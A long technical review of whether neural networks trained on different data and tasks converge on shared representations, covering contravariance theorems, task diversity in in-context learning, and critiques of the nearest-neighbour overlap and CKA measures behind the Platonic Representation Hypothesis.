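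### A proof for hard tasks and minimal networks

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the contravariance principle into theorems about two networks that solve the same task. Its conclusions concern individual units, which makes them stronger than anything Huh and colleagues propose.

The proof relies on the bend in a ReLU unit's output where its input crosses zero. Suppose two units in one network receive the quantities a and b, while the matching pair in another network receives a + b and a − b. Before the ReLU step, an invertible linear map takes one pair to the other. After it, the first network's outputs bend along the lines a = 0 and b = 0, and the second's bend along a = −b and a = b. A linear map between the outputs cannot move these bends, so if the next layer uses these units, the two networks will not be linearly equivalent there. So if two networks are linearly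 equivalent at two successive layers, measured just before the ReLU step, the units that the task uses must match one to one, apart from their scale.

How many units match depends on the task's difficulty, which Yamins and Nayebi define as the smallest number of units a layer needs to reach a given loss. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires at least 600, at least 60 percent of the layer's units must match.

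By a further theorem, if two networks' last layers are linearly equivalent and no layer contains redundant units, their units also match in every earlier layer that meets these conditions. The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable when the task is hard enough and the solutions are minimal.

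Those conditions are demanding. The altered networks of Braun and colleagues don't contradict the theorem because their idle and duplicated units mean they are not minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that ordinary networks may be close to minimal, because enlarging language models keeps reducing their loss, so the added units must be useful. This evidence is indirect. A network may use all of its units for a task that a narrower network could do equally well, and the guarantee then covers only part of the layer.

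The theorem also assumes that the models' last layers are nearly equivalent. Nielsen and colleagues showed that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee this. A version for imperfect equivalence allows errors to grow from the last layer back to earlier ones. If each layer can double the error, ten layers multiply the squared error in the bound by about a million. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the real growth factors for standard architectures or extended the result to models trained on different tasks. They expect less agreement between such models, and regard the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as mostly an empirical claim for now.

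### Tasks that force a map of the world

Models trained on different tasks can share part of their representation if the tasks concern the same underlying quantities. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, worked out which tasks are enough for this to happen.

They imagine a hidden state with D coordinates, such as the ripeness and calorie content of a fruit. At each time step, a network receives a noisy reading of the coordinates, scrambled by a fixed non-linear function. It has to answer N yes-or-no questions at once, each about which side of a boundary the state lies on. With two coordinates, the boundaries are straight lines.

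The theorem covers any network that gives the correct probability of "yes" for every question, given the readings so far. Such a network must encode the best estimate of the hidden state if the readings are noisy and the boundaries face in enough directions to span all D dimensions, which takes at least D questions.

The proof converts probabilities into distances. If each reading has noise with standard deviation 0.2, the average of four readings has noise with standard deviation 0.1. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.84 that the first coordinate is above zero. A bell curve has 84 percent of its area above zero when its centre is one standard deviation above zero, so the estimate of the first coordinate must be 0.1. If the network gives a probability of 0.98 that the second coordinate is above zero, the estimate of that coordinate is about 0.2, which locates the state at (0.1,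 0.2). If both questions had been about the first coordinate, the second would have remained unknown. Without noise, every answer would be exactly 0 or 1, and nobody could recover a distance from it.

A linear map can recover the estimate from the network's internal state when the output units use a sigmoid function, which closely resembles the cumulative bell curve. If random questions greatly outnumber the dimensions, the directions that encode different coordinates also become perpendicular. Vafidis and colleagues call this a disentangled representation.

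Two networks could therefore share no questions and still contain the same map, as long as each set of questions spans the space. This is the clearest case in which diverse tasks, rather than shared ones, produce agreement. But the theorem guarantees only that the map is present in the state from which the network computes its answers. That state can also contain other information, and the steps that produce it can differ between networks.

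Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update an internal state at each time step, on a two-dimensional version of the problem. They then fitted a linear decoder to states from three quadrants of the plane and tested it on the fourth. The decoder explained a median of 96% of the variance (r² = 0.96) in the fourth quadrant, compared with 97% when it was fitted to all four. In higher dimensions, decoding was poor with fewer questions than dimensions and improved once there were at least as many. From that point on, decoding was almost perfect for small transformers with the GPT-2 design, while recurrent networks often needed more questions.

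Noise had the predicted effect. Recurrent networks trained without it did not form a two-dimensional map. With stronger noise in training, three questions worked as well as twelve had with weaker noise, even though the networks answered the training questions less accurately.

Although these maps could be read from both kinds of network, the networks did not share all their features and probably did not share an algorithm. Only about 10 percent of the recurrent networks' units were active at any time, whereas activity in the transformers was not sparse. A recurrent network also processes a sequence by updating a running state, while a transformer can draw directly on every earlier reading.

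Vafidis and colleagues suggest that the diversity of tasks explains the kind of convergence that Huh and colleagues describe. In these experiments, researchers chose the hidden coordinates and wrote every question about them. The explanation is hard to check for large models because nobody has a list of the coordinates behind internet text, or a way to tell whether predicting the next word covers all of them.

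### What changes when a task gets harder

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the contravariance principle by training 3,400 recurrent networks, 50 per condition, each from different random starting weights. They stopped training each network when it reached a fixed loss for its task, so that the networks they compared performed about equally well.

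The networks had four kinds of task:

- remember the last signal on each of several channels;
- compare two pulses separated by a delay;
- produce a sine wave of a requested frequency;
- track a position from speed and direction.

Huang and colleagues measured degeneracy, or how much equally good networks differ, at three levels. For behaviour, they ran the networks on trials longer than those in training, usually twice as long, and calculated the standard deviation of their losses. For dynamics, they fitted each network with a linear rule that predicts its next internal state from recent ones, then calculated how far apart two networks' rules remained after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. For weights, they calculated the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after reordering the units to match as closely as possible, so that networks differing only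 in the order of their units would count as identical.

They then varied four factors. The first was task difficulty, which they raised mainly by adding channels, but also by lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. The second was how much the networks learned new internal features rather than reusing the random ones they started with. The third was the number of units. The fourth was the use of penalties that simplify the weight matrix, either by setting many weights to zero or by reducing the number of independent patterns in it.

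| Factor that increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties on weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

The results for task complexity support the contravariance principle for dynamics, the level that comes closest to an algorithm in a recurrent network. The pattern for dynamics and weights also held with another recurrent design and with a chaotic prediction task. However, the networks still differed. Huang and colleagues found that dynamics differed about ten times as much between networks as between two samples of activity from the same network.

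Huang and colleagues found that the weights moved further from their starting values on harder tasks, so networks with different starting points had more room to end up with different weights. The measure of distance between networks may exaggerate this effect because it depends on the size of the weights. Doubling every weight in two networks would double the distance between them without making their patterns of connections any less similar.

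Learning more features made the networks' dynamics more similar on familiar trials but their behaviour less similar outside the training distribution. Their losses on longer trials were higher and more varied, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting.

The result for size fits the capacity argument, but Huang and colleagues obtained it while holding the strength of feature learning constant as they added units. With the usual setup, widening a recurrent network often weakens feature learning, and larger networks can then differ more from one another in their dynamics.

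Huang and colleagues also compared representations instead of dynamics, measuring how well linear maps could match two networks' activity. The four factors did not have consistent effects on this measure. The researchers argue that recurrent networks compute through the order of their states, which the measure ignores. That is a good reason to prefer the dynamical measure for studying algorithms. But the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about representations, so this study supports it much less than the contravariance result might suggest.

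### From memorised tasks to a general method

Diverse data can also change which method a network appears to use. The most closely studied case is in-context learning, where a trained network learns a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on a simple case, linear regression. Each task has a hidden vector w with eight coordinates. The network receives up to 16 pairs of an input x and a target y, where y is the inner product w·x plus noise, and must predict the target for the next input. The researchers drew a fixed pool of M vectors from a Gaussian distribution, trained the network only on those, and then tested it on new vectors.

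Two methods have known formulas. The memorising method keeps all M vectors and averages them, weighting each by how well it explains the examples, which gives the lowest possible expected loss on the training pool. The general method, ridge regression, estimates w directly from the examples while pulling the estimate slightly towards zero. It has the lowest possible expected loss on new tasks.

Suppose w is a single slope, the training pool contains only the slopes 1 and 3, and the noise has variance 0.25. A new task has slope 2.2. After ten examples with x = 1 and y = 2.2, ridge regression estimates 22 / 10.25 = 2.15. The memorising method estimates 3.00 because it puts almost all its weight on 3, the closer of the two training slopes, and more examples would increase that weight.

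With up to about 64 tasks in the pool, the main transformer performed almost exactly like the memorising method. With more tasks, its performance diverged from that method's and eventually came close to that of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located a threshold by training on more examples from the same pool. The extra training made the network's predictions more like those of the memorising method when the pool had fewer than 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), and more like those of ridge regression when it had more than 2¹⁵ (32,768).

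The threshold varied with the problem and the network. It roughly doubled each time the number of dimensions doubled, from about 2¹⁴ tasks at 8 dimensions to 2¹⁶ at 32. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making that smaller network wider or deeper raised the threshold, although widening the main network had no effect. This complicates the capacity argument, because extra capacity can help a network memorise its training set. Weight decay lowered the threshold, as the simplicity argument predicts, but also made performance worse.

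Above the threshold, the networks learned a method with a higher training loss than memorising would have had. Their agreement with ridge regression therefore came from falling short of the minimum training loss in a particular way.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorising predicts the training tasks better, but it becomes more complex as the pool of tasks grows, while the general method does not. A bias towards simplicity therefore favours the general method at first, but the advantage of memorising grows as training continues. With pools of intermediate size, transformers started close to the general method and later switched to memorising. The same happened in a task about drawing balls from urns and in a classification task. Using three adjustable parameters, Wurgaft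 and colleagues predicted the networks' outputs throughout training almost perfectly without looking at the weights.

Turnbull and Simon (2026) give a more specific account in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They studied kernel machines, which combine fixed features instead of learning new ones. As these models receive more data, they fit simple parts of the training solution before complicated ones. They first predict from the average training task, then learn a term that multiplies each example's target by its input and by the new input, and adds up the products. This term has degree three because it multiplies three quantities, and with many examples it is close to ridge regression. The models learn the higher-degree terms that pick out individual training tasks only much later, so on this account the general method is an early stage in learning the memorising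 one.

Task diversity therefore depends on how closely the pool of tasks matches a Gaussian distribution, which determines the higher-degree terms. A large random pool matches it more closely than a small random one. Turnbull and Simon tested this by choosing the tasks instead of sampling them at random. With four well-placed tasks in three dimensions, a model with fixed random features performed almost perfectly on new tasks and did not memorise the four, even after a billion training samples.

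They also trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks each. The pools differed mainly in kurtosis, a statistic that describes the tails of a distribution. With an ordinary random pool, the network first approached ridge regression and then memorised. When the researchers reduced the pool's excess kurtosis to 30 percent of its usual value, memorising began later. When they removed the excess kurtosis, the network kept generalising for the whole run. Since every pool had 256 tasks, the number of tasks alone cannot explain the result.

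Other work also suggests that the number of tasks is not all that matters. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied another kind of task diversity and also found a switch from a specialised solution to a general one. In a simplified mathematical model, the switch comes when there are as many tasks as dimensions, and *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that it stays there when the training tasks have more structure. The main transformer of Raventós and colleagues, however, needed at least 2,000 tasks per dimension. Beyond linear problems, *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) found that greater task diversity narrowed the gap between performance on old and new tasks, both for a model with fixed features and for one that learned its own.

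Researchers still disagree about what would happen with unlimited training. Raventós and colleagues extended the training of small networks to two million steps, about a billion sequences, and the threshold did not move, so they doubted that their networks were just undertrained. Turnbull and Simon's theory implies that a kernel machine would eventually memorise any finite pool, though perhaps only after an impractical amount of data. A billion sequences may be too few to distinguish these possibilities.

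These comparisons concern only outputs, so they don't show which algorithm a network uses. A network could approximate ridge regression by solving the equations directly or by improving a guess step by step.

### Diversity within a dataset and overlap between datasets

Two models can agree because each saw varied data or because both saw the same data. In the slope example, suppose one network trains on slopes 1 and 3 and another on slopes 0 and 2. If both memorise their slopes, they will estimate 3.00 and 2.00 for a new task with slope 2.2. If both instead learned from large, varied pools, they would estimate about 2.15, even if the pools had no slope in common. Two networks that both memorised slopes 1 and 3 would agree on the wrong estimate of 3.00.

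Reducing the training loss as far as possible therefore makes networks diverge when their pools are small and don't overlap. Huh and colleagues could answer that this problem disappears with scale, because a large enough sample resembles the world it came from, so minimising loss on one also minimises it on the other. The regression experiments fit that answer. Transformers trained on large pools ended up in the same low-loss region of weight space as transformers trained on an endless supply of new tasks, while barriers of high loss separated networks trained on fewer than 8,192 tasks from those trained on the endless supply.

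*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes experiments that varied how much the training data or tasks of two models overlapped. In the data experiments, the two datasets had the same classes, and a chosen proportion of the examples in each class was identical. Models that shared more examples had more similar representations, even though their classes were already the same. Representations were also more similar when the tasks overlapped more, and the two kinds of overlap together had the largest effect.

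This makes the growing similarity of large models harder to interpret. As developers collect more of the internet, each model's data becomes more varied but also overlaps more with other models' data. Another confounding factor, according to Huh and colleagues, is that researchers tend to favour the same designs, partly because those designs suit the available hardware. Shared data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since a comparison of 162 vision models found that training data did not account for the dimensions they shared.

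Training on the same type of task can also fail to make networks with different designs agree. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what a simulated environment would look like after an action. All the predictors were six-layer transformers, but each received its images through a different frozen vision network. Three families of vision network were transformers, and one network, a ResNet, was convolutional. The researchers compared each predictor's internal states with those of a reference predictor by measuring the overlap between nearest neighbours. The reference predictor used a small version of the transformer DINOv2.

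Over ten passes through the data, the predictors attached to the other two transformer families became more like the reference in most environments, while the one attached to the ResNet stayed far from it. The vision networks don't fully explain this rise, because agreement was usually lower in the predictors than in the vision networks at the start of training, then often recovered as the predictors learned.

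Whether architecture caused the remaining gap is less clear. Each predictor learned to predict the features of its own vision network, so the predictors had the same kind of objective but different targets. The ResNet version was also much worse at planning. It pushed a block into place in 26 percent of trials and navigated around a wall in 30 percent, while the reference succeeded in 90 percent of trials on each task. A convolutional system that performed as well as the others would better test whether a shared task can overcome a difference in architecture.

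## How representational similarity is measured, and what it shows

Most of the evidence on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis comes from two measures of how similar models' representations are, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap and centered kernel alignment (CKA). These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two models.

### Two measures and what they ignore

Both measures need a set of n items that both models have processed. If one model takes pictures and the other takes text, each item is a picture with its caption. Because the models' vectors may have different numbers of dimensions, each measure compares how the items relate to one another in model A with how they relate in model B, rather than comparing the vectors directly.

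For overlap, let A(i) be the set of the k items closest to item i in model A, and let B(i) be the same for model B. Then:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

The vertical bars denote the number of items in both sets. Identical neighbourhoods give a score of 1, and neighbours chosen at random give k/(n−1) on average. The score does not depend on how far away the neighbours are, their order within the set, or how everything outside the set is arranged.

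CKA uses every pair of items. After subtracting the average vector from each model's vectors, let Kᵢⱼ be the inner product of items i and j in model A, and let Lᵢⱼ be the same for model B. Then:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

The CKA score is 1 when one table of inner products is a multiple of the other, so the two geometries are the same up to rotation, reflection and overall size. CKA depends on distances, but close neighbours hardly affect it because they are a small share of all pairs and differ little from each other. Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* that pairs of near neighbours made up 1.7 percent of all pairs in one set of captioned photographs and contributed 0.26 percent of the CKA score.

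They also gave every photograph the caption of a similar photograph. Two human judges agreed that about 61 percent of these substituted captions were wrong, yet CKA between a vision model and a text model was 0.66. When they instead shuffled a random fifth of the captions, CKA was only 0.46. So CKA can be high when two models' representations match for kinds of scenes but not for individual scenes.

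Neither measure shows whether a model uses the structure it shares with another, which researchers test by swapping internal states between models.

### Five items with the same neighbours and different distances

Suppose two models each represent five items by a single number:

| Item | Model A | Model B | Nearest neighbour in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | −5 | 1 | Dog |
| Dog | −4 | 0 | Wolf |
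| Cat | −2 | −12 | Dog |
| Car | 5 | 5 | Truck |
| Truck | 6 | 6 | Car |

With k = 1, the overlap is 1, the maximum, even though the distances are quite different. In model A, the cat is 2 units from the dog, and all three animals are far from the vehicles. In model B, the cat is 12 units from the dog, and the wolf is only 4 units from the car.

The numbers in each column already average zero, so there is nothing to subtract. With one number per item, the formula for CKA reduces to the square of the ordinary correlation. Multiplying the two positions of each item and adding up gives −5 + 0 + 24 + 25 + 36 = 80. The squared positions add up to 106 in model A and 206 in model B. So:

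CKA = 80² / (106 × 206) ≈ 0.29

If model B's items were shuffled at random, both measures would average 0.25. The models agree perfectly by one measure but barely more than chance by the other.

The overlap also depends on k. With k = 2, it falls to 0.6, because the wolf's second-nearest neighbour is the cat in model A and the car in model B. With k = 4, every item's neighbourhood contains all the other items, so the overlap is 1 for any two models. We therefore need to know both k and n to interpret an overlap score.

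### The experiments of Huh and colleagues

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. Seventeen were vision transformers, and the rest were convolutional networks, nearly all of which had learned by contrastive training on different image collections. They measured overlap with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested each model on 19 classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model's score was at least 80 percent of the best model's score. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while weak models differed both from the strong ones and from each other.

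This is good evidence that strong vision models are alike, but weaker evidence about why. Many of the convolutional networks were trained on synthetic images, so some of the variety among weak models may come from differences in their training data.

The second experiment compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models included DINOv2 and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. For every pair of models, Huh and colleagues calculated the overlap between every layer of one and every layer of the other, again with k = 10, and kept the highest score.

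Language models that predicted web text better overlapped more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Larger and better vision models also overlapped more with the language models. CLIP scored higher than the models trained without text, but its score fell after further training on image classification. In a separate test, more detailed captions raised the overlap.

The highest scores were only about 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 shows strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. They also say that researchers disagree about the merits of the available measures. Nor have they seen the same convergence in every field. Robotics, for example, has no standard way of representing the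 state of the world.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measures similarity by the overlap between models' nearest neighbors, a method chosen after CKA had shown only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. The paper argues that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similar a model finds an orange and Bill Gates. This is reasonable if the aim is to find some shared structure. But the paper's theory, in which similarity equals pointwise mutual information, predicts that all the inner products match across models, including the one for the orange and Bill Gates.

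A score of 1 is also an unrealistic standard, because even two models of the same kind score only about 0.5. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, used the same kind of Wikipedia data and found a peak overlap of 0.54 between two vision models and about 0.5 between two language models. A newer vision model and a newer language model reached 0.14. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports similar averages of 0.50 among vision models and 0.56 among language models, with CKA of 0.86 and 0.90 respectively. Vision and language models therefore overlap about a quarter to a third as much as two models of the same kind.

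### How width and depth inflate the scores

A rising score is evidence of convergence only if the score expected by chance stays the same. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the score expected by chance changes for CKA.

One cause is width, the number of dimensions d in a layer. In a wide layer, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of two different items is close to zero, while that of an item with itself is still large. The table of inner products is then mostly its diagonal, and any two such tables look alike. For random vectors, the chance value of CKA grows roughly as d/n when d is well below n. With n = 1,024 items, it is about 0.09 for two models with 100 independent dimensions and about 0.5 for two with 1,024. Real layers have correlated dimensions, which makes the effect smaller. The chance value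 of overlap is k/(n−1) at any width, or about 0.01 in the Wikipedia experiment.

The other cause is depth, because Huh and colleagues reported the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. A 12-layer model and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs, while two models twice as deep have 1,152. Even if all the scores were random, the highest of 1,152 would tend to exceed the highest of 288.

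Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling. They paired the pictures with the wrong captions at random, recalculated the best score over all layers, and repeated this many times. They took the level that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceeded as a threshold t. They then rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t

Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.45 with a threshold of 0.38. Their calibrated scores are 0.14 and 0.11, so the large model has the higher raw score but the lower calibrated score.

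Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 across 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original experiment. The correlation for overlap stayed near 0.85. Calibration also weakened the correlation for other measures that depend on distances between all items, but had little effect on it for other neighbour-based measures. Comparisons of video models with language models gave a similar result.

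Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to short distances, and found no agreement after calibration. They concluded that models are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between items. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

The point about inflated scores is clearly right, and anyone comparing raw CKA across models of different widths has to account for it. The new hypothesis is less well supported. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than one of 0.86, but it isn't zero. Gröger and colleagues also argue that their hypothesis is the weaker claim, because matching global geometry would imply matching neighbourhoods. That implication holds for exact matches, but the caption-swapping experiment shows that CKA can be high even when many individual matches are wrong.

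The baseline for overlap can shift too. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) describes a comparison between DINOv2 and models trained on EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The overlap rose with the size of the EEG model, but a baseline from a different shuffling method than Gröger and colleagues' rose about as fast. Their method assumes that any item could equally well have been paired with any other, which is false when the items come in related groups.

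### Fifteen million items instead of a thousand

In a set of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very close. A picture of a car may have other cars, a motorbike and a garage among its neighbours because the set contains nothing closer. Two models could agree on those neighbours even if their representations captured little more than that the picture shows a vehicle.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the set. One of them is Alexei Efros, the critic from Berkeley. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours among a million Wikipedia items, and then among 15 million captioned images from the web. For DINOv2 and an OpenLLaMA model with three billion parameters, the results were:

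| Neighbours compared | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nearest | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 nearest | 0.058 | 0.001 |

Pairs of models of the same kind did much better on the larger sets, with overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger sets do not make agreement impossible. Koepke and colleagues give an example of how a vision model and a language model can find different but sensible neighbours. Given a picture of a car, the vision model may find another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

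A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is below one in a million here. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score above chance is not enough to show convergence.

The overlap stayed stable when k grew with the set so that it always covered the nearest 1 percent of items. On a million items, the trend with language ability likewise vanished for the ten nearest neighbours and returned for the nearest 1 percent. Comparisons of text with video and text with sound showed similar drops, although they used smaller sets and fewer models.

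The "local" neighbourhoods behind the Aristotelian hypothesis are broad, because Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, or about 1 percent. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details within them differently.

They also checked whether the original trend had continued. They tested 55 language models on the 1,024 Wikipedia items and fitted a line to the older ones. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the line predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than those models' average overlap did. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

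In another experiment, they used pictures with several captions each and captions with several pictures each. The overlap fell as they added more captions or pictures. This result is better evidence about the measure than about the models. If a set contains twelve pictures for one caption, a picture's nearest neighbours will mostly be other pictures with that caption, while the caption's neighbours will be different captions. This mismatch arises even if both models represent the scene in the same way.

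Finally, they used a captioning model to write long descriptions of ImageNet photographs, to test whether captions with too little detail explain the gap. They computed the distances between all pairs of items in each model, then compared models by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two models order those distances. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models up to about 100 to 250 words, but not beyond that. At that length, the agreement was 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between vision models by rank correlation, and 83 to 92 percent by CKA.

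Most of the agreement was in a few broad directions of variation. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest directions in each model, the rank correlation was about 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. Agreement between models of the same kind did not fall this way.

One of their results fits less well with the conclusion that only coarse categories are shared. Within single ImageNet classes, agreement between vision and language models on the order of distances was 77 to 85 percent of the level between vision models. For distances between class averages, agreement was 0.79, about 84 percent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, relative to the agreement between vision models, vision and language models agree about differences among pictures of one class almost as well as about differences among classes. The finest neighbourhoods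 clearly don't match, but the models seem to share some structure finer than categories.

### Separating neighbours from distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to a different part of the Aristotelian argument. Overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them, so a difference between their results could come from the scale of the comparison or from the use of distances.

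To separate the two, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the shortest total length. Two models agree to the extent that their trees contain the same links, regardless of the links' lengths. In the five-item example, both trees link the wolf to the dog, the dog to the cat and the car to the truck. The last link, between animals and vehicles, runs from the cat to the car in model A and from the wolf to the car in model B. The trees therefore share three of their four links.

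Tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, on the same 204 pairs of models with the same calibration. You et al. concluded that models converge on relations among items at both local and global scales.

They then made both measures sensitive to distance. Each shared link or neighbour counted fully only if its length was the same in both models, after adjusting for overall scale. The penalty for a mismatch depended on a strictness setting τ:

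weight = exp(−|log(distance in A / distance in B)| / τ)

For a pair of items whose distances differ by 10 percent, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. The average scores fell as follows, as a share of the score that ignores distances:

| Strictness | Neighbour overlap | Tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| τ = 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| τ = 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

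Scores have to fall as the standard gets stricter, so the table alone doesn't show that distances fail to converge. But scores also rose less with model size as τ shrank, at both scales, which is stronger evidence. Larger models were more alike in which items they represented as related, but this trend mostly disappeared when their distances also had to match closely.

The table also suggests that the mismatches are moderate. The first two rows are about what we would expect if the distances between shared neighbours typically differed by 10 to 20 percent. But this level of agreement may be easy to achieve, because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway.

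### Stronger and weaker criteria

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argues that these studies disagree partly because their tests differ in strength. A strong test requires two models to have the same distances between all items. A weaker test requires only that all the distances are in the same order. A still weaker one requires that, for each item, the other items are in the same order of distance, and a weaker one again requires only that each item has the same k nearest neighbours. Tests that compare spanning trees fall outside this sequence, because the order of all distances determines the tree but the separate rankings for each item do not.

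A pair of models can pass a weak test and fail a stronger one, as the pair in the five-item example does. The theory behind the Platonic hypothesis predicts that models will agree on distances, which is the strongest test here, but the main evidence for the hypothesis comes from testing whether they agree on neighbours, which is one of the weakest.

Shi and colleagues then examined the drop that Koepke and colleagues had found. With k fixed at 10, a larger set brings the tenth neighbour closer, so the test depends on finer distinctions. As the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between different vision models fell by a little more than half, and the overlap between language models trained from different random starting weights hardly fell. When they kept k/n constant, scores for k = 10 and k = 100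 differed by at most 4 percent.

They therefore attribute the drop at least partly to the change of scale, which means 0.135 and 0.008 are not measurements of the same thing. This doesn't refute Koepke and colleagues, who also say that the test becomes finer as the set grows. Both groups find that vision and language models agree on broad neighbourhoods and mostly disagree on very small ones.

Their objection to the spanning trees casts more doubt on whether global agreement grows with model size than on whether it exists. Every spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 percent of those shared by a vision model and a language model, so tree overlap mostly repeats the one-neighbour overlap. But they also make up about 85 percent of each tree, so they would dominate the shared links even if the models agreed equally well about the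 rest. The remaining links connect separate groups of items, such as animals and vehicles. Models shared more of these than chance would predict, so some global agreement exists, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that larger models shared more.

Their most important criticism concerns calibration. The chance value of CKA for a pair of layers is √(pq)/(n−1), where n is the number of items and p and q are the layers' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions in which their vectors vary substantially. With 1,024 items, the chance value is about 0.05 if each layer has 50 effective dimensions and about 0.2 if each has 200. When Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions and took the best score over all layers, the layers with the most effective dimensions largely set the threshold, but different layers may have given the best real score. If the threshold grows faster with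 model size than the real score does, calibration can erase or reverse a trend, as in the earlier example of 0.14 and 0.11.

Shi and colleagues checked this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models, using the best score over all layers:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
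| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The CKA trend survived only in Pythia, where the real score grew faster than the threshold. But when Shi and colleagues chose either the middle or the last layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. The CKA trend may therefore have disappeared because they searched over layers before calibrating, and they leave the question of global convergence open.

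Their results don't establish global convergence either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The results also depended heavily on how the vectors were prepared. Huh and colleagues had cut off extreme values before rescaling every vector to the same length. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ models, this method gave trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Rescaling without the cut-off gave trends of −1.00 and −0.92. Trends that change sign with such a detail are weak evidence for or against convergence, and here the problem affects neighbour overlap as much as CKA.

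Vision and language models differ in which items are closer together, as well as in how much closer. If the only difference were a stretching of the scale, with short distances a little longer in one model and long distances a little shorter, their neighbours would agree perfectly even though CKA would be lower. Shi and colleagues tested for this and found that, after allowing for a change of units, stretching explained about 0.1 percent or less of the remaining difference in a typical pair.

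### Points still in dispute

Researchers now mostly agree that strong vision and language models share more structure than chance would produce, but much less than two models of the same kind do. They disagree about whether this similarity is still growing. Herbst and colleagues compared 21 language models, including newer ones, with the vision model DINOv3. On the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, a language model's overlap with DINOv3 had a correlation of 0.46 with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On detailed captions written by people, the correlation was 0.66. It was still 0.59 after a language model cut those captions to a tenth of their length, which suggests that clarity matters more than length.

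This weakens the claim that the trend has stopped, although the result depends on which ability is tested. Herbst and colleagues found that overlap had a correlation of 0.73 with scores on a science test but no significant correlation with those on a test of mathematical word problems. The better captions also raised the overlap above 0.3, higher than the overlap between CLIP's image and text vectors. Because all these tests used 10 neighbours out of 1,024 items, they show that broad agreement may still be rising with ability but don't measure the finer agreement that Koepke and colleagues found missing.

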